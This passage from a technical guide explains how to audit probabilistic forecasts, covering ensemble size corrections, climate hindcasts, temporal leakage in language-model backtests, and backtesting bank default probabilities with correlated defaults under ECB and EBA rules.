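|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30,000 | ±0.5 points |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 297 | ±5 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 60 | ±12 points |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | ±17 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 cells provide about as much information as two independent cells. Adding more cells from the same area would barely help, but adding years or distant regions would help.

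Errors can also persist from one year to the next, for example when a slow change in the ocean affects several winters. If each year's error has a correlation of r with the previous year's, and the link fades steadily over time, the effective sample size of n years is about

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

For 30 years and r = 0.2, that is 20 years.

Auditors rarely know these correlations, so it is often easier to resample whole years. Suppose a bank has ten years of records with 1,000 loans a year, and its advisor gives every loan a 1% chance of default. The yearly defaults are 6, 7, 5, 8, 6, 30, 18, 8, 6 and 6, which add up to the expected 100. To find the margin of error, the auditor:

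1. draws ten years at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and keeps all the loans of each year together
2. computes the observed-to-expected ratio for the drawn years
3. repeats this 1,000 times or more and takes the middle 95% of the ratios.

Treating the loans as independent gives an interval of about 0.8 to 1.2. Resampling by year widens it to roughly 0.6 to 1.5, because the result depends heavily on how often a draw includes the year with 30 defaults. If bad years follow one another, as they do here, the auditor can resample blocks of two or three consecutive years, but ten years contain too few separate blocks for a reliable interval.

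Short records of past cases can be misleading. Manzanas, Torralba and colleagues (2022) write that the reliability of seasonal forecasts is difficult to estimate because most hindcasts (forecasts run for past dates) are so small. *Forecast verification* adds that skill scores, which compare a forecast with a simple reference, are unstable in small samples, and more so for rarer events.

### Correcting scores for a small ensemble

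Hindcasts take a lot of computing, so forecasters often run fewer ensemble members for past dates than for live forecasts. A small ensemble scores worse on average even if the model is perfect, because the share of members that predict the event is only a rough estimate of the model's probability. If that probability is p and the ensemble has M members, the sampling error adds p(1 − p)/M to the expected Brier score.

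Suppose the true chance of a warm season is one sixth in half of the years and one half in the others, and the model knows which is which. With unlimited members it would score 0.194, better than the 0.222 of a forecaster who always says one third. With five members it would score 0.233 and look worse than that forecaster. The fix is to subtract an estimate of the noise. If k of the M members predict the event,

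fair Brier score = (k/M − y)² − k(M − k) / (M²(M − 1))

where y is the outcome, as in the ordinary Brier score. On average this gives the score of an unlimited ensemble.

A forecaster who uses an uncorrected score could choose the wrong system. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) shows that the usual logarithmic score can rate a large but biased ensemble above a smaller unbiased one. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes that the uncorrected CRPS also rewards overconfidence. Fair scores assume that the members behave like independent draws from one distribution, so they can fail after any processing that links the members.

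Language models have a similar problem because their answers vary between runs. If one run's probability has a standard deviation of s, averaging R runs leaves s²/R of noise in the Brier score. For an advisor that says 1% on average, a standard deviation of one percentage point adds 0.0001 to the score of a single run, as much as advisor D lost by doubling every risk. An auditor should subtract this noise when comparing two models tested with different numbers of runs, but should leave it in if loan officers act on a single run.

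### The signal-to-noise paradox

If an ensemble is calibrated, the real world behaves like one more member, so the average of the members should predict reality about as well as it predicts a single member. In some seasonal forecasts it predicts reality better. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox, and they measure it with the ratio of predictable components (RPC):

RPC = (correlation of ensemble average with reality) / (correlation of ensemble average with single members)

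If the first correlation is 0.6 and the second is 0.3, the ratio is 2. The model captures a real pattern but makes it too weak relative to random variation. Its probabilities therefore stay too close to the base rate, which gives a calibration slope above 1.

A few live winters would not have been enough to reveal the signal-to-noise paradox, in which a model's signal is weaker than the real one. Two groups reported it in 2014 from hindcasts of winter weather over the North Atlantic, according to Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024) in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*. *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2015) examined a 24-member ensemble and found it very probable that the model's signal was too weak.

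Longer hindcasts have since made the paradox less certain. *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability* found that 20-year samples could show it while 40-year samples did not. In 110-year hindcasts, parts of the North Atlantic had a ratio above 1 late in the twentieth century but not in its early or middle decades. Weisheimer and colleagues report no period in which the ratio was robustly above 1 for the main pattern of North Atlantic winter pressure. A few extreme winters account for most of the effect. Participants at a 2023 workshop in Oxford agreed that the paradox remained unsolved.

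The estimated ratio of predictable components depends on ensemble size. *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (Roberts, 2026) shows that the original formula gives half the true ratio when the predictable signal makes up 4% of the model's variance and the ensemble has 24 members. Roberts corrects this by subtracting the noise left in the ensemble average. In small samples, the corrected signal variance can be negative, or the corrected correlation above 1. Roberts recommends reporting these impossible values instead of trimming them, because they are a sign that the sample is too small to measure the signal.

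An auditor who finds an AI advisor underconfident should be similarly careful. If a bank stretched its advisor's forecasts as the AIA team did, using a factor estimated from a few good years, the advisor could be overconfident in the next recession.

### Judging old climate projections

Climate projections look decades ahead and depend on assumptions about how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit. A good model can therefore give a bad projection if those assumptions are wrong. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separated errors in the model from errors in the assumed emissions for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001.

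They first compared projected warming with observed warming from the publication date onward. They called a projection consistent if the 95% interval for the difference included zero, and 10 of the 17 passed. They then divided the warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap:

implied response = F × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

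F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the implied warming from a doubling. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection. Its middle scenario, which Hansen thought the most plausible, overstated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than it did in reality. Correcting for this leaves an overstatement of about 21% (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

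Separating the errors can also show that a forecast was accurate partly by luck. A 1970 projection by Mitchell scored 0.91 for temperature, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. Its score fell to 0.41 when Hausfather and colleagues accounted for forcing. The projection had combined too little forcing with too strong a response to it, and the two errors had offset each other. The adjustment changed which models scored well, but the average across all the projections was 0.69 on both measures.

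The adjustment depends on knowing the real forcing. That forcing is still uncertain, mainly because of aerosols, the small particles that mostly cool the planet (RealClimate, 2019). Consistency is also easier to achieve when the interval is wide.

A bank can also separate errors in the advisor's economic assumptions from its other errors if it logs those assumptions. Suppose the advisor assumes 5% unemployment and gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 1% chance of default. Unemployment reaches 8%, and 18 borrowers default, for an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.8. The auditor reruns the same version of the advisor with 8% unemployment and gets an average default probability of 1.6%, for a ratio of 1.1. Most of the error therefore came from the unemployment assumption. The bank still acted on the 1% forecast, so the auditor should report both ratios. If the assumption was not logged, the developer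 could later choose one that makes the advisor look better calibrated.

Hausfather and colleagues tested models only on the years after publication because modellers sometimes tune them to the past, so a hindcast is not always an independent test. This problem is much larger with a language model.

### Replaying the current version on old files

To replay an advisor, the auditor runs the current version on old case files, with the same instructions and settings as in live use, and scores its forecasts against the known outcomes. Ten years of the bank's loans would provide about 100 defaults immediately.

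Each file must show the figures as they stood on the forecast date. The trial registry in Fezzi's test did not do this, and company accounts can have the same problem. The energy company Enron, for example, drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*).

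*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes this problem, where later facts appear in the input, from one where the model's weights already contain them. Cleaning the files solves only the input problem.

**Memory from training.** A model's training data may include the outcome of a past case. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's share price rose or fell on 29 July 2020, giving it only the company's name, its ticker and the date. The model put the probability of a rise at about 99.99%. The shares had soared that day after news of a government loan. The bank's small borrowers are unlikely to appear in training data, but a model's forecast for a loan file from January 2020 may still reflect training data about the pandemic that followed.

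Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not make past cases a fair test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only what anyone could have known before 2023. The models still did much better on questions that closed before their training ended than on questions that closed afterwards. The instruction removed only 48% of this gap. Models trained for reasoning had larger remaining gaps, although 98.8% of their written explanations did not refer to later events.

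**Retrieval from the web.** If the advisor can search the web, a date filter will not keep later facts out. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for information on about 390 forecasting questions, limiting results to pages dated before each question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date, and others showed a recent headline beside an old article.

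On 93 questions with such a page, a model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues. This gap is close to a worst case, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions whose answers had leaked. They recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead. Paleka and colleagues warn that even then, a modern search engine may rank old pages using later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

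The cases that still have files may differ from those the advisor will see. A bank knows the outcomes only of loans it made, so a replay tests the new version only on borrowers whom an older version or a loan officer approved. A study's closing date can also reveal answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that sees the question in a 2025 test can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been scored until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one benchmark were trivial for this kind of reason. The bank can avoid this second problem by including every loan whose 12-month window has closed, whatever the outcome.

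### How leakage hides miscalibration

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model partial memory as a pull towards the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 for no memory to 1 for full memory. The leak lowers the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w) of its leak-free value, so w = 0.5 already gives 75% of the improvement from full memory.

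Leakage also distorts a calibration audit, as the same formula shows. Advisor D gave 1,000 cases a 2% risk each, so its forecasts added up to 20 events, but only 10 occurred. With w = 0.5, its forecasts become 51% for the 10 cases that end in the event and 1% for the other 990. They now add up to 15, and the observed-to-expected ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Leakage moves the ratio towards 1 whether the advisor overstates or understates risk. The leaked forecasts also separate the outcomes perfectly, because every case at 51% ends in the event and no case at 1% does. A nearly perfect AUROC on old loans should therefore make an auditor suspect leakage.

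### Testing for leakage

The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that closed after each model's cutoff, and four still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. The models could not have memorised the answers, but they had more information about the world near their cutoffs than about the months that followed. The same effect may explain part of the gap that Li and colleagues attribute to memory. Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of data from the replay alone can separate leakage from skill and recent knowledge.

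An auditor therefore needs something from outside the replay. One option is to look for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff, since useful background knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with a control that cannot have seen the outcomes:

leakage = (target's rise in Brier score after the cutoff) − (control's rise over the same dates)

The auditor adds the result to the target's Brier score on the older cases. The control must lose background knowledge at the same rate as the target. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage with a better-matched control, but the estimated leakage rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

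Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by planting answers in the training data of one of two otherwise matched models, and the methods detected the leak at the right date. When they applied the methods to commercial models, they found a significant jump of 0.078 in Brier score for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They measured this jump against forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes occurred. When they used other companies' models for comparison instead, the jump was smaller and not significant.

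These tests are not sensitive enough for the bank. The smallest leaks they could reliably detect were about 0.05, while the Brier score of a calibrated 1% forecast is only 0.0099. So for rare events, an auditor has to look at individual cases.

Gao and colleagues' recall query is better suited to this. The auditor gives the model only a company's name and a date, asks whether the company defaulted in the following year, and allows "unknown" as an answer. In their stock data, Llama's tendency to answer rather than say "unknown" fell almost to zero after its training cutoff. Before the cutoff, its forecasts were more accurate where that tendency was strong. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio from the model's memory and uses it as a benchmark for the model's real forecasts. The recall query can miss general knowledge of later events, such as a recession.

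*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's explanation into separate claims and checking when each became known. This catches later facts that appear in the explanation. It cannot prove that the model used no later facts, because Li and colleagues found that an explanation can look clean even when the model relied on them.

The safest way to avoid leakage is to use only cases whose outcomes came after the model's release. Stated cutoff dates are less reliable. Paleka and colleagues got a GPT-4o model with a stated cutoff of October 2023 to give the date of a meeting in mid-November, though the answer might have been a guess. Benchmarks set in simulated worlds also avoid leakage, but they don't include cases from the bank's own borrowers.

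### Carrying evidence from an old version to a new one

Suppose version 1 estimated a 1% chance of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, and 13 defaulted. The bank now uses version 3, which has no outcomes yet. The auditor can use the evidence from version 1 to help assess version 3 in five steps.

1. **Check the replay.** Run version 1 again on its own frozen files. If its forecasts no longer add up to about 10, the files or settings differ from live use. This requires the developer to keep version 1 available.
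2. **Replay version 3 on the same files.** Suppose its forecasts add up to 15. The observed-to-expected ratio is 13/15, or 0.87, but leakage may have pulled it towards 1.
3. **Run both versions on new applicants.** Nobody knows these outcomes, so neither version can have read them. Suppose version 1 gives an average of 1% and version 3 gives 1.5%.
4. **Estimate version 3's ratio without the replay.** Version 1's borrowers defaulted at 1.3 times the stated rate. If that still holds, the new applicants' true rate is about 1.3%, and version 3's ratio is 1.3/1.5, again 0.87. The 95% interval for version 1's default rate, 0.7% to 2.2%, becomes about 0.5 to 1.5 for the ratio. If steps 2 and 4 disagree, the auditor should look for leakage or a change in the kind of people applying.
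5. **Give the old evidence less weight than new outcomes.** The audit plan might count it at half, so that 13 defaults against 15 expected become 6.5 against 7.5. No formula gives the right weight, so the auditor should fix it before the new outcomes arrive.

The interval in step 4 reflects only the small number of defaults. It does not account for any change in version 1's error, and a match in the total can hide differences between groups. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison separately for farm loans and shop loans, and count how many borrowers each version places above the bank's 2% threshold for review.

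Suppose version 3's first 1,000 loans then complete their 12 months with 22 defaults against 15 expected. The new outcomes alone give a ratio of 1.47. Adding the old evidence at half weight gives 28.5/22.5, or 1.27. The auditor should report both figures and drop the old evidence once version 3 has enough defaults of its own.

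## Auditing default probabilities when defaults come in clusters

In the ten-year loan record used above to show resampling by year, 48 of the 100 defaults fell in two consecutive years. A recession pushes many borrowers into default at the same time. An auditor who treats each default as independent evidence will mistake the effect of a recession for an error in the advisor's probabilities, but an auditor who attributes every bad year to the economy will never detect that an advisor understates risk.

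### The yearly backtest

In banking, a backtest compares default probabilities (PDs) with later defaults. At the start of the year, the bank freezes a list of its borrowers who are not in default and records each borrower's grade, which is a group of borrowers with the same PD. Twelve months later, the bank counts the defaults in each grade, divides by the number of borrowers listed in that grade, and compares the result with the grade's PD.

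The audit result depends on how defaults are counted. Under the ECB's guide to internal models (2025), a borrower is in default after being behind on a material amount for more than 90 consecutive days, or earlier if the bank considers full repayment unlikely. A borrower who stops paying in November may therefore not count as being in default until the next test year.

The guide also counts every borrower on the frozen list as one, including those who leave during the year. Suppose 200 of the bank's 1,000 borrowers repay halfway through the year, and the risk is even over time. A 1% yearly risk then produces nine expected defaults instead of ten. This isn't a problem if the bank estimated its PDs from default rates counted in the same way. But a language model's PDs would seem slightly too high if they were based on every borrower staying for 12 months. The count also leaves out rejected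 applicants, whose outcomes the bank never sees.

### The Jeffreys test

The ECB's 2019 instructions tell banks to compare PDs with defaults using the Jeffreys test. It starts from the Jeffreys prior, a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution over possible default rates. If D of N borrowers default, the updated distribution is

Beta(D + 1/2, N − D + 1/2)

The p-value is the probability that this distribution gives to rates at or below the stated PD. A small p-value means that the PD is probably too low. For 1,000 borrowers at a stated 1%:

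| Defaults | p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 13 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.002 |

Under the test's instructions, banks report the p-value, but there is no set pass mark. With a 5% limit, the test flags a grade at 16 defaults, as the exact binomial test does. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) found identical rejection rates for the two tests in simulations of grades with 500 to 10,000 borrowers.

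The test is one-sided because supervisors worry mainly about banks that hold too little capital. Four defaults give a p-value of 0.98 and raise no alarm, although they suggest the advisor overstates risk. An auditor who also cares about overstatement needs a second test in the other direction.

The final PD that banks test includes overrides and any margin added for caution. Suppose the advisor estimates 1%, the bank raises this to 1.3%, and 16 borrowers default. The p-value is 0.20 for the bank's figure but 0.04 for the advisor's, which is one more reason to log both.

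The 2019 instructions still appear to be in use. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) still require large banks to report validation results for their credit models in a standardised format, and Casellina and colleagues cited the 2019 text for the Jeffreys test in April 2026. The ECB updated its separate guide to internal models in June 2026, but according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, it removed only the material on credit conversion factors, which estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw.

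The larger problem is that the Jeffreys test assumes defaults are independent. The ECB says it considers the limits of statistical tests when interpreting the results, but the p-value itself is not adjusted for a recession.

### A model of good and bad years

The usual way to allow for recessions is the one-factor model, which also underlies the formula for bank capital in the international Basel II agreement. It gives each borrower a financial position V for the year:

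V = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × e

S is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The asset correlation, ρ, sets how much the economy matters. A borrower defaults if V falls below a threshold, chosen so that the chance of default over all possible years equals the PD. In a year with a known S, the chance of default is

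p(S) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × S) / √(1 − ρ) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, set ρ at 12%, the lowest value in the Basel II formula for corporate loans. With that value and a PD of 1%, the years look like this:

| Kind of year | S | Default rate | Defaults among 1,000 |
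|---|---|---|---|
| Good: one year in six is better | 1 | 0.22% | 2 |
| Middling: half of all years are worse | 0 | 0.66% | 7 |
| Poor: one year in six is worse | −1 | 1.74% | 17 |
| Bad: one year in 20 is worse | −1.645 | 3.06% | 31 |
| Very bad: one year in 100 is worse | −2.326 | 5.25% | 53 |

A calibrated advisor will seem to overstate risk in most years and badly understate it in a few. The bank had 5 to 8 defaults in eight of the ten years on record and 30 and 18 in the other two, which fits this pattern well.

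The table also gives the new alarm level. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor needs the default rate that only one year in 20 exceeds:

p(−1.645) = Φ( (−2.326 + 0.346 × 1.645) / 0.938 ) = Φ(−1.872) = 3.06%

For 1,000 borrowers that is 30.6 defaults, so the alarm threshold rises from 16 to about 31. Borrowers' individual luck can shift the exact figure by about one default.

Adding borrowers provides little extra information. An asset correlation of 12% produces a correlation of about 1.2% between one borrower's default and another's. By the formula for grid cells in the section on hindcasts, the 1,000 borrowers therefore carry only as much information as 78 independent ones. A million borrowers would carry only as much as about 85.

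### False alarms or missed errors

Each alarm level has a serious cost. The table shows how often each one goes off in a single year.

| | Alarm at 16 | Alarm at 31 |
|---|---|---|
| True risk 1%, independent defaults | 4.8% | almost never |
| True risk 1%, asset correlation 12% | 20% | 5% |
| True risk 2%, independent defaults | 85% | 1% |
| True risk 2%, asset correlation 12% | 47% | 20% |

An auditor who ignores correlation between defaults will wrongly reject a calibrated advisor about one year in five. These false alarms come in recessions, when many banks would receive them at once. An auditor who allows for the correlation avoids most of them, but fails to detect a true risk twice the advisor's estimate four times out of five. Correlation also makes the first auditor's lower alarm threshold less likely to detect a doubled risk, because a true risk of 2% produces only about 14 defaults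 in a typical year.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, covered both approaches in its 2005 Working Paper 14. Casellina and colleagues take their basic binomial test from that paper and also cite Dirk Tasche's chapter in it. Tasche warned that assuming defaults are independent exaggerates the significance of a high default rate, and he developed a version of the test for correlated defaults.

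The case for the lower alarm threshold is that supervisors would rather investigate a sound model than miss an unsound one. The case against it is that repeated false alarms make banks recalibrate models that were right, which costs money and makes the models less stable. A bank that raised its default probabilities after every recession would also tend to overstate risk in the recovery.

The choice of the asset correlation, ρ, matters as much as the choice of test. Casellina and colleagues cite research that estimates asset correlations of between 5% and 10%, while the regulatory values range from 4% to 24%. For 1,000 borrowers with a predicted default probability of 1%, a correlation of 5% sets the alarm threshold at about 24 defaults. The test then has roughly a 30% chance of detecting a true probability of 2%. A correlation of 24% raises the threshold to about 41 defaults. The audit plan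 should therefore fix ρ in advance.

The plan can also use both alarms. Fewer than 16 defaults would need no explanation. From 16 to 30, the auditor would look for other evidence, such as default rates at similar banks. At 31 or more, the economy alone would be unlikely to explain the defaults.

### This year's risk or the long-run average

An auditor needs to know what a PD means before choosing an alarm level. A PD of 1% may mean that 1% of these borrowers are expected to default this year, given the current economy, or that 1% of such borrowers default per year, averaged over good and bad years.

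For capital models, the ECB's 2025 guide requires banks to estimate each rating grade's probability of default (PD) from the long-run average of its one-year default rates. This stops capital requirements from depending too heavily on the latest year's defaults.

Whether a default count passes the audit can depend on what the 1% referred to. The bank recorded 18 defaults in one year. If 1% was a long-run average, 18 passes, because it is well below the alarm threshold of about 31. If 1% was a forecast for that particular year, and the advisor's information already covered the state of the economy, the auditor should allow only for chance variation specific to individual borrowers. The threshold is then 16, so 18 fails, with a Jeffreys p-value of 0.01.

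Most real forecasts fall between these cases, because an advisor has some information about the coming year but not all of it. The auditor should allow for what was still uncertain about the economy on the forecast date. That means making less allowance for a weak economy if the advisor gave a 1% default probability the year after 30 borrowers had defaulted than if it gave 1% before the recession began.

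The 1% PD exactly matched the average default rate over the ten years, but it was a poor forecast for individual years, too high in eight and too low in two. In the year with 30 defaults, the true average PD was probably near 3%, above the bank's 2% threshold for reviewing loans by hand. The bank should not use a long-run PD to make this year's decisions, however well calibrated it is.

A portfolio's average PD can change with the economy even when each grade's PD is a fixed long-run average, because borrowers move between grades. If borrowers move from a 1% grade to a 3% grade in a recession, for example, the average PD rises. The auditor should therefore check how borrowers moved between grades as well as the default rate within each grade.

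A language model's default probability can be an estimate for the coming year or a long-run average, depending on whether the bank asked "Will this borrower default in the next 12 months?" or "How often do borrowers like this default in an average year?" The auditor should test the answer against whichever one the bank asked for.

### Eight years of European bank models

In a staff paper from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for banks in the EU, Casellina and colleagues test PDs on a much larger scale than one bank can. They used regulatory data from 45 banks on loans to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024. The data contain 2,250 observations, each covering one grade at one bank in one year, with a median of 1,140 borrowers per observation.

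The first check was a one-sided binomial test of every grade at the 5% level, assuming independent defaults. It rejected 301 observations, or 13.4%, which accounted for 16.7% of the money at risk.

They then extended the one-factor model to let the economy persist from year to year:

S this year = ψ × S last year + a new shock

Here ψ is the serial correlation, which measures how strongly one year resembles the next. The data suggest a value of about 40%, but eight years are too few to measure it well, and the earlier research cited in the paper often finds about 80%. With a serial correlation of 80% and an asset correlation of 5% to 10%, the share of exposures in rejected grades fell to between 3.5% and 2.9%.

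| Year | Average PD divided by default rate | Exposures rejected, independent defaults | Exposures rejected, ρ = 5% and ψ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.2 | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| 2018 | 1.4 | 26.0% | 6.7% |
| 2019 | 1.4 | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 1.4 | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| 2021 | 1.9 | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 17.2% | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 1.4 | 12.1% | 0% |

In simulations with an asset correlation of 5%, the uncorrected test, which assumes that defaults are independent, rejected correct PDs of 0.5% between 10% and 28% of the time and correct PDs of 5% between 22% and 37% of the time. False rejections were most common in the grades with the most borrowers, because adding borrowers narrows the test's allowance for individual luck but doesn't reduce the effect of the economy.

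The actual rejection rate of 13.4% is near the bottom of that range, so it is poor evidence that European banks understate risk in general, especially as their average PD was about 1.5 times the default rate. With the lower asset correlation, the corrected test rejected 83 observations, or 3.7%, which is less than the 5% expected by chance if every PD were exactly right.

The size of the correction depends on whether the model lets serial correlation make the economy more variable as well as more persistent. The EBA version does, so a 5% asset correlation with 80% serial correlation gives the same one-year alarm as an ordinary one-factor model with an asset correlation of about 13%. Other researchers rescale the shocks to keep the economy's overall variability the same, in which case serial correlation would leave the one-year alarm unchanged. Casellina and colleagues do not claim that their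 version is more realistic, and they present the results as a range. The rejected share is 5.5% with an asset correlation of 5% and the 40% serial correlation seen in the data.

A pass-or-fail count also doesn't show how large the errors are. In 2023, one grade with 9,493 borrowers had a PD of 1.54%, so its bank expected 146 defaults. The grade had 166 and failed. With four fewer defaults, it would have passed, and because it held about €29 billion of loans, the year's rejected share would have fallen from 17.2% to 13.5%.

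Casellina and colleagues therefore calculated how the errors affected capital. They raised each rejected PD to the lowest value that would have passed, then recalculated the Tier 1 ratio, which divides a bank's core capital by its risk-weighted assets. The ratio for all the banks together was originally 15.7%. It fell by only 0.10 percentage points under the independence assumption and 0.04 points with the correction, but the worst-affected bank's ratio fell by 1.4 points under the independence assumption.

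There is reason for some caution about the improvement after 2020. From 2021, the data came through a new reporting system with more error checks, and banks may have added larger safety margins to their PDs. The average default rate fell from 2.0% in 2017 to 1.1% in 2021 and 2022, and was only 1.4% in 2024. The sample contains no year with a surge in defaults, so it cannot show whether the PDs are high enough to cover one.

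### Errors that persist

A single bad year may reflect the economy, but an understated PD should repeatedly produce too many defaults. The EBA paper tests for this using order statistics, which are values ranked by size. The analyst compares the second highest of a grade's yearly default rates with a limit, so that one exceptional year does not decide the result.

For a PD of 1%, an asset correlation of 5% and eight years of data, the limit is 2.27%. It rises to 2.66% for 15 years, because a longer record will contain more extreme years. For ten years the limit is about 2.4%. The second-highest rate in the bank's record is 1.8%, so its advisor passes.

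Adding years of data raises the test's power beyond what adding borrowers can achieve. If the asset correlation is 12% and the years are independent, this test has about a 49% chance of detecting a doubled risk over ten years, compared with about 20% for the corrected test in one year. If the asset correlation is 5%, the chance rises from about 30% in one year to about 82% over ten. But few AI advisors will stay in use for ten years, so most of that record would have to come from replaying old files, which risks leakage.

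The order test found 16.1% of exposures in failing grades, compared with 12.1% for the uncorrected binomial test on 2024 alone. It also detected problems in grades with lower PDs that the one-year test missed. However, it assumed that economic conditions in one year are independent of those in the next. In simulations with a serial correlation of 40%, it rejected correct PDs 11% to 12% of the time instead of 5%, so some of the 16.1% are probably false alarms.

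The bank-by-bank results are more convincing evidence of persistent error. Three of the 45 banks had failing grades in all eight years, and at one of them those grades held more than half of the exposures in every year from 2018 to 2024. Among banks with failures in at least five years, almost 85% had one in 2024. About a fifth of the banks had no failures. A weak European economy cannot easily explain why the same few banks kept failing while others passed.

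### What a supervisor can see

A bank that sees only its own defaults cannot easily tell whether a high default rate reflects a poorly calibrated advisor or a bad year for the economy. A supervisor can tell more easily by comparing the bank with others that lent in the same economy.

Suppose ten banks each have 1,000 similar borrowers with a stated PD of 1%. That figure is correct at nine of the banks, but the tenth bank's true PD is 2%. In a median year with an asset correlation of 12%, the nine banks have about 59 defaults between them and the tenth has 14. That is below both alarm levels, so the tenth bank's own backtest would not flag it. But if all ten banks had the same risk, each of the 73 defaults would have a one-in-ten chance of being at the tenth bank, and the chance of 14 or more there would be 1.3%.

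The comparison works because the state of the economy affects all ten banks and largely cancels out, which leaves mostly the borrowers' own luck. It has limits:

- With ten banks to compare, at least one will reach 14 or more by luck about 12% of the time. The supervisor should use a stricter limit or wait for a second year.
- The banks' borrowers must face similar conditions. A bank that lends to hotels may have a bad year when a bank that lends to farms does not.
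- An error that all the banks share will not show up. If all ten use the same AI advisor and it understates every risk by half, none of them will stand out.

European supervision is moving towards this kind of comparison. In 2025 the ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models, and banks' requests for approval triggered more than 90% of them. From 1 October 2026, banks can start using most material changes to their credit models soon after submitting a complete application, according to the ECB (2026). This lets inspectors concentrate on riskier cases, such as models that stand out when the ECB compares banks. If a change lowers a bank's risk weights, a floor limits the capital benefit until the ECB has inspected the new model. Faster changes will leave fewer years of outcomes for each version, which makes comparisons between banks more valuable.

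An auditor at a single bank can make a rougher comparison with public data. Banks that use internal models must already publish certain comparisons of their PDs with their default rates, and Casellina and colleagues note that outsiders could use these to repeat the paper's analysis.

### Portfolios with no defaults

Some portfolios, such as loans to governments or large banks, can go for years without a default. The observed default rate is then zero, which is not a credible estimate of the true risk. Pluto and Tasche proposed using an upper confidence limit as the probability of default instead. The rule of three is the simplest case of this method, to which they added a way to share evidence between rating grades.

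They assume only that the bank has ranked the grades correctly. In their example, 100 borrowers are in grade A, the safest, 400 are in B and 300 are in C, and none defaults. Grade A can be no riskier than B or C. The most cautious assumption about A is therefore that all three grades are equally risky, which gives 800 borrowers without a default. If defaults are independent, the 95% limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/800) = 0.37%

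For grade B, the most cautious assumption is that B is as risky as C, so the calculation uses the 700 borrowers in the two grades combined. For grade C, it uses only the 300 borrowers in that grade.

| Grade | Borrowers used | One year, independent defaults | One year, ρ = 12% | Five years, ρ = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.16% |
| B | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% | 0.18% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% |

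Allowing for correlation roughly triples the one-year limits, because a year without defaults may just have been a good year. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with no events, the rule of three gave a limit of 0.3%, but with an asset correlation of 12% the limit is about 1.1%, so the record is still consistent with a true risk of 1%.

Five years without defaults lower the limits a great deal. But Pluto and Tasche assumed a correlation of only 0.3 between the economy in one year and the next, which makes years far apart almost independent. If the correlation is 0.8, as in research that the EBA paper cites, five years without defaults are weaker evidence and the limits should be higher.

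The limit also depends on the chosen confidence level. For grade A with independent defaults, it is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche suggest that levels below 95% are more suitable for estimating a PD. An auditor instead needs the limit to find out which stated PDs the record can rule out. Stated PDs of 0.1% and 0.3% for grade A are both compatible with a year without defaults.

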